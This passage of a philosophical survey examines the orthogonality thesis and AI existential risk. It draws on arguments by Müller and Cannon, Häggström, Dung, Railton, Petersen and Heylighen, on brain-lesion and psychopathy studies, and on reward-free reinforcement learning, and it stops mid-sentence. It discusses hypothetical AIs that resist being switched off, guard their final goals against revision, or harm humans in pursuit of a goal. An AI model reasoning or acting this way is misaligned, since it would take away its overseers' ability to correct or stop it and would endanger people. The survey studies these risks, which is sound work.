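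A moral superintelligence might still be unsafe for humans. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine would have reason to convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. For example, someone who gave it a 20% chance, and thought it would remove all danger if true, should reduce a 10% estimate of the risk to 8%.

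### Reconsidering goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that both premises of the standard argument for AI risk are true when read in the right way, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about superintelligent AI escaping human control concerns *general* intelligence, while the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, holds only for *instrumental* intelligence.

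On this reading, the argument is invalid. General intelligence is the kind that humans have, and humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then be true only of that part.

One way to repair the argument is to use the instrumental sense throughout. But programs that play Go far better than any human don't threaten our survival, because they consider only moves on a board. To be dangerous, a machine would have to look beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it could not win if someone switched it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back from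 the board to think about its power supply can't step back further and consider whether winning at Go matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that it should keep its promises, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thinking but not the second.

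The other repair is to use the general sense throughout. Defenders of the thesis must then explain why a superintelligence would not improve its goals. Müller and Cannon list four possible explanations and say that human beings are evidence against all of them, since people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström goes through the same list:

| Possible explanation | Häggström's answer |
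|---|---|
| It could not reflect on its final goals | No. By definition it can do what humans can |
| It could reflect on them but would not | It sometimes would, though it is unclear how often |
| It would reflect but never revise them | Nearly right. It would revise them only in unusual situations |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | No. An AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

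The defence therefore depends on the claim that a machine would usually reflect on its goals without revising them. Häggström argues that it would judge any proposed new goal by its present one. Dung, in a plain-language summary of his article, compares this to playing for a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who wants the other side to win, since you might then switch teams. You may be able to change your loyalty, but being able to revise a goal does not give you a motive to do so.

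Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine: the machine can consider it, or it can come to believe it. AlphaGo+++ could consider everything on Müller and Cannon's list. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" just means fewer wins at Go, then it is false that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If it instead means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine would agree that the killing had negative utility but do it anyway, because its goal is to win at Go, not to keep the commandments.

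This explains why the machine's thoughts about how to win affect its plans and its other thoughts don't. But as Häggström recognises, the explanation assumes that moral words have no objective meaning that would motivate any intelligent agent who understood it. If they had such a meaning, the machine might have to stop. Müller and Cannon's challenge therefore leads back to the Tall Order.

Müller and Cannon consider whether a superintelligence might have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that this claim would need a substantial defence of its own and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The second point seems wrong. As Dung says, the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so it already allows for a machine that reasons very well about ethics but has no motivation to act on its conclusions. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a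 superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But the paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation, and is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

Their appeal to human experience is harder to answer. People seem to change what they value for its own sake, even when the change doesn't serve their old values. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat, and people value many things besides basic drives for their own sake. Dung's better reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

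Häggström thinks humans are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about them. He says we can't see clearly what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try out different ones and are easily influenced by other people. The closest human he can find to a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin.

That may describe a maximiser well, but the AI that people build may not be one. A system with many vague and conflicting goals might revise them much as people do. This would count against the prediction that final goals stay fixed, but it would not show that the revisions lead towards morality, since people who rethink their lives sometimes become kinder and sometimes join violent movements.

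Müller and Cannon's argument counts against the possibility claim only for general intelligence, and they grant the claim for instrumental intelligence. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe. So someone can concede their point about the word "intelligence" and still worry about such a machine.

### Learning to care

Dung's replies assume that a machine could acquire all the relevant abilities without its motives changing. The moral philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests this might be difficult. If engineers built a general intelligence and then added ethics as an extra part, someone could remove it without making the machine less intelligent. But sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may have a common root, in which case removing the second would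 seriously damage the first.

Railton's evidence comes mostly from children. Babies need to predict the people around them, and by nine months they can work out what someone is trying to do. To predict accurately, they must represent other people's wants and beliefs as different from their own, which moral thinking also requires. Children who are better at this tend to form better relationships with their peers. In their second year, toddlers will help a stranger who has failed at a task, without encouragement or reward. By three or four, children question rules from authority figures if they think the rules are unfair or cause undue harm.

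Railton also argues that learning depends on trust. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked would never learn anything, and she would learn very little if she refused to rely on other people. So humans start out trusting and cooperative and become more selective with experience. According to Railton, two-year-olds are about as good as chimpanzees at solving problems alone, but the children can work together and share the rewards. He treats this willingness to cooperate as a basic faculty of learning, alongside perception and memory.

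Railton's classroom polls suggest another link between moral judgement and ordinary social understanding. He asked his students at the University of Michigan about variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In one version, you can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man, who steps onto the track and dies. Between 60% and 70% of the students said you shouldn't. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander sees the wave, steps onto the track and dies. Between 70% and 90% said you should. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning to the man, but not for waving to the workers. Railton infers that we judge actions partly by asking what sort of person would do them, using the same mental models we use to predict behaviour.

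The polls were informal, as Railton acknowledges, and at most they support a link between moral and social *understanding*. Caligula would need excellent models of other people too. The argument about cooperation is a bigger threat to the orthogonality thesis, because a disposition to cooperate is a motive, not just knowledge. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, critics must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks none of the arguments he discusses attempts this, but Railton comes closer than Dung allows.

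Even so, a learner might cooperate only as a means to something else, as a swindler can be a model employee until he has access to the accounts. One of Railton's examples is a community of self-driving cars that share their data, and so learn safe driving more quickly than cars that use data to compete. But those cars could cooperate fully with each other without caring about pedestrians. Railton recognises that Machiavellian individuals can be intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. A machine that could work with copies of itself might be able to build such a community as well as exploit one.

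Railton concludes that superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines grew up among us. That reason to treat us well would last only while we are useful. As Dung notes, Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his view is compatible with the possibility claim. If Railton is right, the independence claim is weaker, because very capable systems would tend to acquire moral sensitivity by default. The buildability claim is weaker too, because engineers could not freely remove that sensitivity and keep the capability.

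### Petersen's ethical paperclip maximiser

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a stronger conclusion from premises that Bostrom accepts. Petersen first points out that "maximise paperclips" is far too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap at once, or whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left for it to clip. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but not all, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

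It is not obvious how anything could reconsider its final goal. To learn that one goal is better than another, a machine needs a standard, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Without a standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and returns to it in *Machines learning values* (2020) as the first of three philosophical problems about teaching values to machines. His solution is that the standard could be coherence. The machine would adjust its ideas about its goal and its beliefs about the world until they fitted together as well as possible. Coherence can guide reasoning, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

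Unlike Korsgaard, Petersen doesn't rely on coherence alone to exclude Caligula. He adds some facts that a superintelligence would know about itself:

1. To carry out long plans, a machine needs its goals to remain coherent over time.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant that continues its project.
3. The same is true looking backwards. The human designers started the project, so their intentions help determine what the goal is. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
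4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either, so even a machine built by a mad scientist would have to take everyone's goals into account.
5. Finding the goal that best fits everyone's goals is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The step to the designers' intentions is doubtful. A machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted without taking this as a guide to what it should do, just as people who know that natural selection gave them a sex drive because it led to children still use contraception. The step from the designers to everyone else is weaker still. The lack of a sharp line between the two groups doesn't make them the same, just as midnight is very different from noon even though no sharp line separates day from night. Coherence alone would also allow many ways of completing a vague goal, including one in which useless paperclips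 count.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and notes that his claims are much less plausible together than separately. Six independent steps, each 82% likely to be right, would have about a 30% chance of all being right. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". So even if the argument works, it doesn't refute the possibility claim for simple goals. It would limit the complex goals that a superintelligence could keep, and therefore the range of goals that people could build into one.

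### Values inherited from evolution or from text

Railton and Petersen think that learning could bring moral concern with it. In the August 2026 paper where he doubts that a maximiser could cope with its options, Heylighen explains how knowledge and values could have developed together in living things. Animals evolved internal mechanisms that reject bad choices before those choices can kill them. For example, an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors". In humans they include pain, beliefs and social norms. They direct our attention to what matters, and because they often conflict, none of them takes over completely.

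Heylighen thinks that language models acquire a simpler version of this from human writing. If you ask a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly condemn the killing, because people usually do. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

Zero is too strong, and Heylighen accepts that users can bypass a model's safeguards. But his examples make it plausible that a system acquires competence and conventional values together when it learns both from the same texts. That counts against the independence claim for language models trained in the ordinary way. However, if a model's values come from its texts and from human feedback, different texts and feedback might give it different values. His account of where the values come from is therefore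 quite favourable to the buildability claim.

His argument that intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant also proves less than he wants. He calculates that a game of chess allows about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, too many for any computer to check. Yet chess programs beat the best human players, and the features they treat as relevant in a position have nothing to do with ethics. Heylighen can reply that the real world is far more open-ended than chess, but that alone would not make the relevant features ethical.

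The paper also contains a tension. Heylighen argues that we need not fear power-hungry AI, because human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. Animals acquired that desire through competition, he argues, and AI has a different history. This applies the orthogonality thesis to one desire. If great reasoning ability can exist without ambition, it is hard to see why it could not also exist without kindness. Heylighen could say that AI learns kindness from human texts, but those texts also contain a good deal of ambition.

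### Ties on both sides

Several of these authors are hard to place inside or outside the AI risk community. Häggström places himself inside it, although he stated the objection from moral realism most clearly. Dung works at a university, received funding from the German education ministry, and published in *Analysis*, a mainstream philosophy journal. But he wrote the article to defend a premise of the argument for AI risk, so it is only partly outside support. The forum argument about pleasure and paperclips also comes from inside the community.

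Müller and Cannon criticize the risk argument, but Müller had edited the journal issue that contained Bostrom's 2012 paper and had written a survey of expert opinion with Bostrom. Müller and Cannon thank Armstrong and Häggström for comments, and Häggström's reply thanks Armstrong and Müller. Petersen thanks Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Niagara University's *Dr. Steve Petersen Offers Outlook on Coexistence of Humans & Robots* presents Petersen's chapter as a rebuke to Bostrom, but Petersen says he is playing devil's advocate and agrees that the danger deserves serious attention.

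Railton's general theory comes from outside the AI risk community. In an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he presents moral learning as part of general learning and draws on studies of how animals look for food. But he was in contact with the community when he applied the theory to superintelligence. He thanks Bostrom and Russell in his 2020 chapter, and the same year he was a guest on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk (*Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, 2020). Heylighen, at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is outside the community, but he wrote his paper partly to show that fears of human extinction are mistaken, so he had as much of a stake in the answer as Bostrom did.

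The replies that defend the thesis also differ in how much they draw on work from outside the AI risk community. Dung's answer to the argument from moral truth has good outside support, because it uses a distinction that Hare drew in 1963 to explain moral language. The claim that a machine would protect its present goals from revision comes from Omohundro and Bostrom.

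## People who know right from wrong and are not moved

Dung's defence of the orthogonality thesis uses an imaginary professor who understands morality and doesn't care about it. Neurologists and psychologists have studied real people who seem to resemble her. These researchers wanted to treat patients, assess offenders and explain personality, so both they and their aims were well outside the AI risk community. Their findings are good evidence that a person can reason well about ethics and still behave badly. But the patients who show this most dramatically also became very bad at running their own lives, which makes them doubtful models for a superintelligence.

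### Patient EVR

The best-known patient, EVR, was a husband and father with a good job when he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it when he was 35, along with frontal lobe tissue that it had damaged. The worst of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the case in 1985. Damasio retold it at length in *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, and called the patient Elliot.

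After the operation, EVR could no longer organise a day's work. When he was asked to sort a client's documents, he might stop to read one until evening, or spend the afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or size. He lost his job and then several others. He put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, against his friends' warnings, and went bankrupt. He divorced, briefly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

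Doctors at first found nothing wrong with his brain function. His IQ was in the superior range, and he scored average or better on every part of the test. EVR also found it easy to do a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, though Damasio had expected him to fail because most people with frontal damage do badly on it. The chapter gives no IQ score from before the tumour, so his earlier ability can only be judged from his career. A group study, *The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions Involving the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, found a similar pattern in people who had surgery for the same kind of tumour. Everyday functioning declined more after surgery in patients with ventromedial damage than in those with damage elsewhere, though it declined in both groups. The two groups did not differ afterwards in intellect, memory or language.

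Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver gave EVR five tests of social and moral knowledge to find out whether he had forgotten how people ought to behave. Saver and Damasio reported the results in 1991.

| What EVR had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Suggest how someone who has broken a spouse's flower pot could prevent a row | Normal |
| Describe what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
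| Explain how a newcomer to a neighbourhood came to have good friends there | Excellent |
| Pick the cartoon showing how a social situation will probably turn out | Normal |
| Decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and justify the answer | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

The scale in the last test comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People at stage 1 think about avoiding punishment, those at stage 4 about maintaining the social order, and those at stage 5 about individual rights and the social contract. Only about 11% of middle-class American men get beyond stage 4 by age 36, so EVR reasoned about ethics at least as well as most men his age.

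These tests mostly asked him to list or predict things, and seldom to choose. At the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable options, he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" He described the collapse of his life as calmly as if it had happened to someone else. He also said that topics that had once stirred strong emotion in him no longer did. Damasio proposed that feelings normally mark some options as attractive and others as bad. Without them, EVR could think of many things to do but had little sense that any was better than the rest.

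Results from the Iowa Gambling Task support this explanation. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes the task. Players draw from four decks of cards, and each card wins or loses them money. Two decks lose money in the long run, but the totals are too hard to track consciously. Healthy players gradually come to avoid the bad decks, and their skin shows a small stress response before they reach for one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show the response. Damasio found both poor decisions and flat emotions in all 12 such patients he had studied.

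But flat emotion cannot be the whole explanation. Schneider and Koenigs point out that many of these patients are unusually irritable. In bargaining games, they are also more likely than other people to reject an unfair offer that would have made them money.

### Do such patients have moral beliefs?

The philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients as evidence against moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. She argued that the patients sincerely judge acts to be right or wrong but are not moved by those judgements. In her model, the ventromedial cortex connects moral thinking to the brain's emotional and motivational systems, and damage to it cuts the connection but leaves the beliefs in place. If she is right, the link between judging and caring depends on how human brains are wired, and a different mind might lack it.

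In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) defended this argument against Michael Cholbi. Cholbi accepted that the patients reason normally about morality and are unmoved, but he doubted that they believe what they say. Someone can correctly infer that if enslaving people is wrong, selling them is wrong, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replied that the patients also give ordinary answers to direct questions, such as whether it is wrong to sell human beings, and that they could not get these answers from an "if" statement alone.

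Cholbi also argued that these patients are bad at reading other people's minds, and so may be unreliable about their own. But as Roskies pointed out, their difficulty is with recognizing other people's feelings. They often fail to notice when a remark has embarrassed someone, but they do well on standard tests of whether someone understands that others can have false beliefs.

Other philosophers had already raised different objections, and Roskies cites Kennett and Fine's *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"* for three of them: that such people lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what others think (Hare's "inverted commas" sense), and that they are motivated after all. The first is hard to reconcile with EVR's results. He grew up with a normal brain, and Roskies compares patients like him to people with damage to the hippocampus,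 who struggle to form new memories but keep their old ones.

The objection that these patients are motivated after all is harder to dismiss. Most of what Damasio reports about EVR's life is foolish rather than wicked, and Greene and Haidt (2002) note that such patients are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others. A man who cannot stick to his own plans may still want to be honest, but only as weakly and unsteadily as he wants other things.

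EVR was not practically rational, so his case doesn't refute conditional internalism, which can make an exception for such people. It could count against strong internalism, which allows no exceptions. But Dung argued that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if strong internalism is true, so Roskies's argument supports the orthogonality thesis less than it first appears to.

Research published after Roskies's reply suggests that the damage also changes some moral judgements. According to Schneider and Koenigs, patients are more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Plenty of moral philosophers agree with them, so this alone would not be a sign of confusion. But the patients are also more lenient towards people who try to harm someone and fail, as if a bad intention mattered less to them. So the damage may affect moral understanding as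 well as the connection between judgement and action.

People who suffer the damage very early in life have greater difficulties. One patient, J.P., was born with severely damaged frontal lobes. His intelligence was average, but he lied constantly, stole cars, got into fights and was expelled from school. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with early damage approve of more blatantly selfish violence than people whose damage came in adulthood. Roskies's explanation is that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep them.

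Such cases are rare, so any conclusion is tentative. They fit Railton's suggestion that moral learning depends on emotional and social capacities, because a child without those capacities did not learn morality properly. They also fit Bostrom's suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire motivating moral beliefs, because J.P. still reached average intelligence.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths look more like the philosophers' amoralist than EVR does. The diagnosis combines callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths understand morality and ignore it, or never properly understand it.

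*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. The researchers gave each man 21 moral dilemmas. Some involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and others involved harming someone with his own hands. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). In a separate test, the psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly under pressure, though the other men's did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge but don't care about it.

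The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study compared 14 psychopaths with 35 healthy men, so it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. On four of the dilemmas, psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to approve of the harm. The dilemmas also ended by asking "Would you" do it, which is a question about conduct, so an honest amoralist could think an act wrong and still answer yes. Psychopaths who gave the same answers as everyone else may have been describing what they thought a good person would do. To check for lying, the researchers asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, but a practised liar would also know the expected answers to those questions.

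The study also provides little evidence about high intelligence. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only seven of the psychopaths, and these averaged 82, well below the population average of 100.

Other studies suggest that psychopaths do have impaired moral judgement. Healthy adults, and even young children, distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. In work by James Blair and others, psychopaths typically treated the two as equally forbidden. One interpretation is that they know there are rules but don't grasp why some matter more. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* takes this view, arguing that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and use moral language to manipulate others or to fit in. Another possibility is that offenders in custody call everything forbidden to make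 a good impression.

The dispute matters for internalism, because a psychopath who makes no genuine moral judgements cannot be a counterexample to it. It matters less for orthogonality, because a man who understands that cruelty is wrong and ignores this may be just as dangerous as one who never understood it, if both are equally good at getting what they want. Whether people with callous aims tend to be less intelligent is more relevant to the thesis.

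### Intelligence and the dark triad

Psychologists often study callousness outside prisons by measuring the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook with no firm moral standards). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) examined two plausible hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence. Clever people might exploit others because they are good at it (the "evil genius" hypothesis), or less clever people might use manipulation to make up for what they lack (the "compensatory" hypothesis). The review combined 48 independent samples and found no consistent relationship that would support either.

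*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) analysed 143 studies and again found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and these traits. There is much more evidence on psychopathy (192 separate results) than on narcissism or Machiavellianism (15 each). Michels did find a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy, known as Factor 2. That may partly reflect how psychologists measure Factor 2, since a criminal record raises a person's score and less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch.

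A summary by the website Clearer Thinking gives the correlations. They ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the 2013 analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in Michels's, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Clearer Thinking also tested 701 people and found larger negative correlations between IQ and two unpleasant traits, narcissism and sadism, but practically none between IQ and Machiavellianism:

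- **Narcissism:** −0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.27 to −0.13.
- **Sadism:** −0.24, with an interval of roughly −0.31 to −0.17.
- **Machiavellianism:** −0.02, with an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.05.

These intervals allow only for chance, and one sample may be unusual in other ways, so the meta-analyses deserve more weight.

The table shows what such correlations mean in practice if intelligence and a dark trait both follow a bell curve. It gives the number of people above and below average in intelligence who would score above average on the trait.

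| Correlation | Above-average intelligence | Below-average intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (highest in Michels) | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| −0.06 (lowest in Michels) | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| −0.24 (sadism, Clearer Thinking) | 42.3% | 57.7% |

With a correlation of −0.06, knowing someone's IQ would barely help in guessing whether they were callous. Someone more intelligent than 999 in every 1,000 people would be expected to score only about 0.2 standard deviations below average on callousness. The link between intelligence and sadism would be noticeable across a large group, but there would still be many intelligent sadists.

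Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are, but the effect here is small at most. Michels excluded tests with a reliability below 0.60. If both tests in a study were only that reliable, an observed correlation of −0.06 would imply a true one of about −0.10. The variation between studies is a bigger concern. It was large, and Michels could not explain most of it, so an average near zero might combine positive correlations in some groups with negative ones in others.

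Michels cites research suggesting that the dark traits share low "Honesty-Humility", a personality trait covering sincerity, fairness and modesty, and that this trait is unrelated to cognitive ability. If so, clever people are on average no more honest or fair than others. This is weaker evidence about kindness, because a person can be scrupulously honest and fair without being especially moved by suffering.

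Among humans, then, intelligence and callousness are nearly independent, as the independence claim predicts for intelligence and goals in AI systems. If decency came mainly from intelligence, more intelligent people would be noticeably less callous, but the meta-analyses show little sign of this. That weakens Aaronson's suggestion that ability and good aims normally go together, although Aaronson was writing partly about education, which is not the same as IQ.

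But humans vary within a narrow range. Height might barely predict who scores most among professional basketball players, even though being tall is an advantage in basketball. The most and least intelligent people in these studies have brains of the same basic design, and most grew up among people who taught them how to behave. If some kind of moral insight appeared only at a level of intelligence far beyond ours, no study of humans could detect it.

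### Would a machine need feelings to plan?

EVR is awkward evidence for orthogonality because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. EVR did well at all three in tests, but he could not plan the next few hours of his own life, and IQ tests did not measure the abilities he had lost. Schneider and Koenigs describe similar failures in other patients with ventromedial damage. These patients draw up unworkable household savings plans. When searching for a flat, they take longer than healthy people and find fewer suitable places. Their preferences are also less consistent, so a patient who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may still choose Z over X.

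EVR became less responsible and, by Bostrom's standard, less intelligent at the same time. This fits Railton's idea that practical intelligence and moral sensitivity have a common root. Psychopathy offers some support too, since it often comes with impulsiveness, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

But these patients lose much more than moral concern. They choose badly even when only their own money is at stake, and they keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it. Their failures suggest that a planner needs some effective way to treat certain outcomes as better than others, but they don't show that it must value the *right* outcomes. A paperclip maximiser would meet that need by ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips produced.

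The patients' moral and practical problems might also occur together only because of where the damage is. The ventromedial cortex has no sharp borders, and tumours and strokes often damage several areas at once, so one injury could impair two abilities that don't depend on each other. Schneider and Koenigs leave open whether the region has one central function or several separate ones. If it has several, a machine might have the practical ability without the moral concern, even though the same injury removes both in humans.

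If the connection does depend on human wiring, however, EVR's moral knowledge is also a poor guide to what machines will be like. His case shows at most that one kind of brain can work out good answers to moral questions without reliably acting on them. This supports the possibility claim by undermining the assumption that anyone who can reason well about ethics must behave well. But EVR is not an example of a highly capable planner with terrible aims. He had trouble pursuing any aim for long, and the psychopaths whose IQs Cima and colleagues knew had below-average intelligence.

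## Machine-learning systems whose objective can be swapped

Engineers come much closer to giving a machine new aims while leaving the rest of it unchanged than anyone can with a patient like EVR. They want the same robot to walk in one job and crouch in another, so they look for ways to develop a skill once and reuse it for new objectives. Nearly all of them have ordinary engineering or scientific aims, and their results are more direct outside support for the buildability claim than anything in moral philosophy. But the systems are narrow, and it is debatable whether they have final goals.

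### Exploring first and getting the reward later

A reinforcement learner normally receives rewards while it explores. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked what it could achieve if it had to explore without any. They describe the learner's world with three numbers: S, the number of states (situations the learner can tell apart); A, the number of actions available in each state; and H, the horizon, or number of steps in an episode before the world resets. Each action leads to a next state with some probability, which the learner does not know at the start.

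The task has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The learner acts for many episodes and records which states it visited and what it did there. It receives no reward.
2. **Planning.** The learner can no longer act in the world. Someone gives it a reward function, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each action in each state. From its records alone, it must find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected total is within a small margin ε of the best possible.

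The reward function can be anything, including one that an adversary designed to be difficult.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm explores using artificial goals. For each state and each step, it gives a reward only for being in that state at that step, and learns a policy for getting there. It then collects data by following a random mixture of these policies, and counts how often each action led to each state. Once the real reward function is supplied, a standard planning method uses these counts to find a good policy. The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they contribute very little to the total reward, whatever the reward function.

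The main theorem limits how much exploration this takes. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the number of episodes is at most

*c* × [H<sup>5</sup>S<sup>2</sup>A*ι*/ε<sup>2</sup> + S<sup>4</sup>AH<sup>7</sup>*ι*<sup>3</sup>/ε]

Here *c* is a constant and *ι* = log(SAH/(*p*ε)), which grows slowly. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. After collecting these episodes, the learner can plan for any number of reward functions without more data.

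This flexibility can require much more exploration. A learner that knows its one reward function in advance needs roughly SAH<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that in the worst case a learner that must be ready for any reward function needs at least about S<sup>2</sup>AH<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. That is S times as many, so a world with 1,000 states could take 1,000 times as much exploration. The number is higher because the learner has to know how likely each separate result of an action is, whereas for a single reward it only has to know how good the results are on average.

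Later work reduced the amount of data needed in some cases. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes algorithms whose data requirements depend less on episode length. It also describes an algorithm for a learner that must serve only N reward functions. The data this algorithm needs grows with S instead of S<sup>2</sup>, and with the logarithm of N. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) removes the need for extra data in "linear" worlds, where rewards and transitions depend in a simple way on features the learner already knows.

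Jin and colleagues, who worked at three American universities and Microsoft Research, had a practical motive. Engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until a system behaves as they want, and restarting the learning after each adjustment wastes data.

### One map, two opposite plans

In an example with three states, a hospital robot carrying medicine starts in a corridor that leads to a ward and an incinerator room. It can turn left, turn right or wait. An episode lasts three steps, and once the robot enters either room it stays there.

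The robot steers badly. While exploring without a reward, it turns left 100 times and ends up in the ward 80 times and the incinerator room 20 times. It also turns right 100 times and ends up in the ward 10 times and the incinerator room 90 times. From these counts it can calculate how long it should expect to spend in each room under each plan. If it turns left at once, it has two steps remaining, so it can expect to spend 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 of them in the ward and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the incinerator room.

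The hospital now supplies a reward function that gives 1 point for each step in the ward and −1 for each step in the incinerator room. A saboteur supplies the opposite. (Jin and colleagues' scores run from 0 to 1, but rescaling them would not change which plan is best.)

| Plan | Steps in ward | Steps in incinerator room | Hospital's score | Saboteur's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1.6 | 0.4 | **1.2** | −1.2 |
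| Turn right | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 | **1.6** |
| Wait, then turn left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wait, then turn right | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot turns left when given the hospital's reward and right when given the saboteur's. It makes both plans from the same map and learns nothing new in between. If someone had mislabelled the two rooms in the records, the robot would go to the wrong room with either reward.

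Armstrong's existence proof relied on AIXI, which no computer could run. Jin and colleagues' algorithm can run, and it is provably near-optimal for every reward function on its states. But the guarantee is useful only in small worlds. A world that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and no learner could visit them all. The theorem therefore can't be used to rebut Heylighen, who doubts that a single-minded maximiser could cope with a world as rich as ours.

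### Robots that take a reward after training

The columns in the table for time spent in each room don't depend on anyone's reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021), neural networks learn to estimate such quantities in worlds too large to list state by state. They call the result a forward-backward representation. It works as follows:

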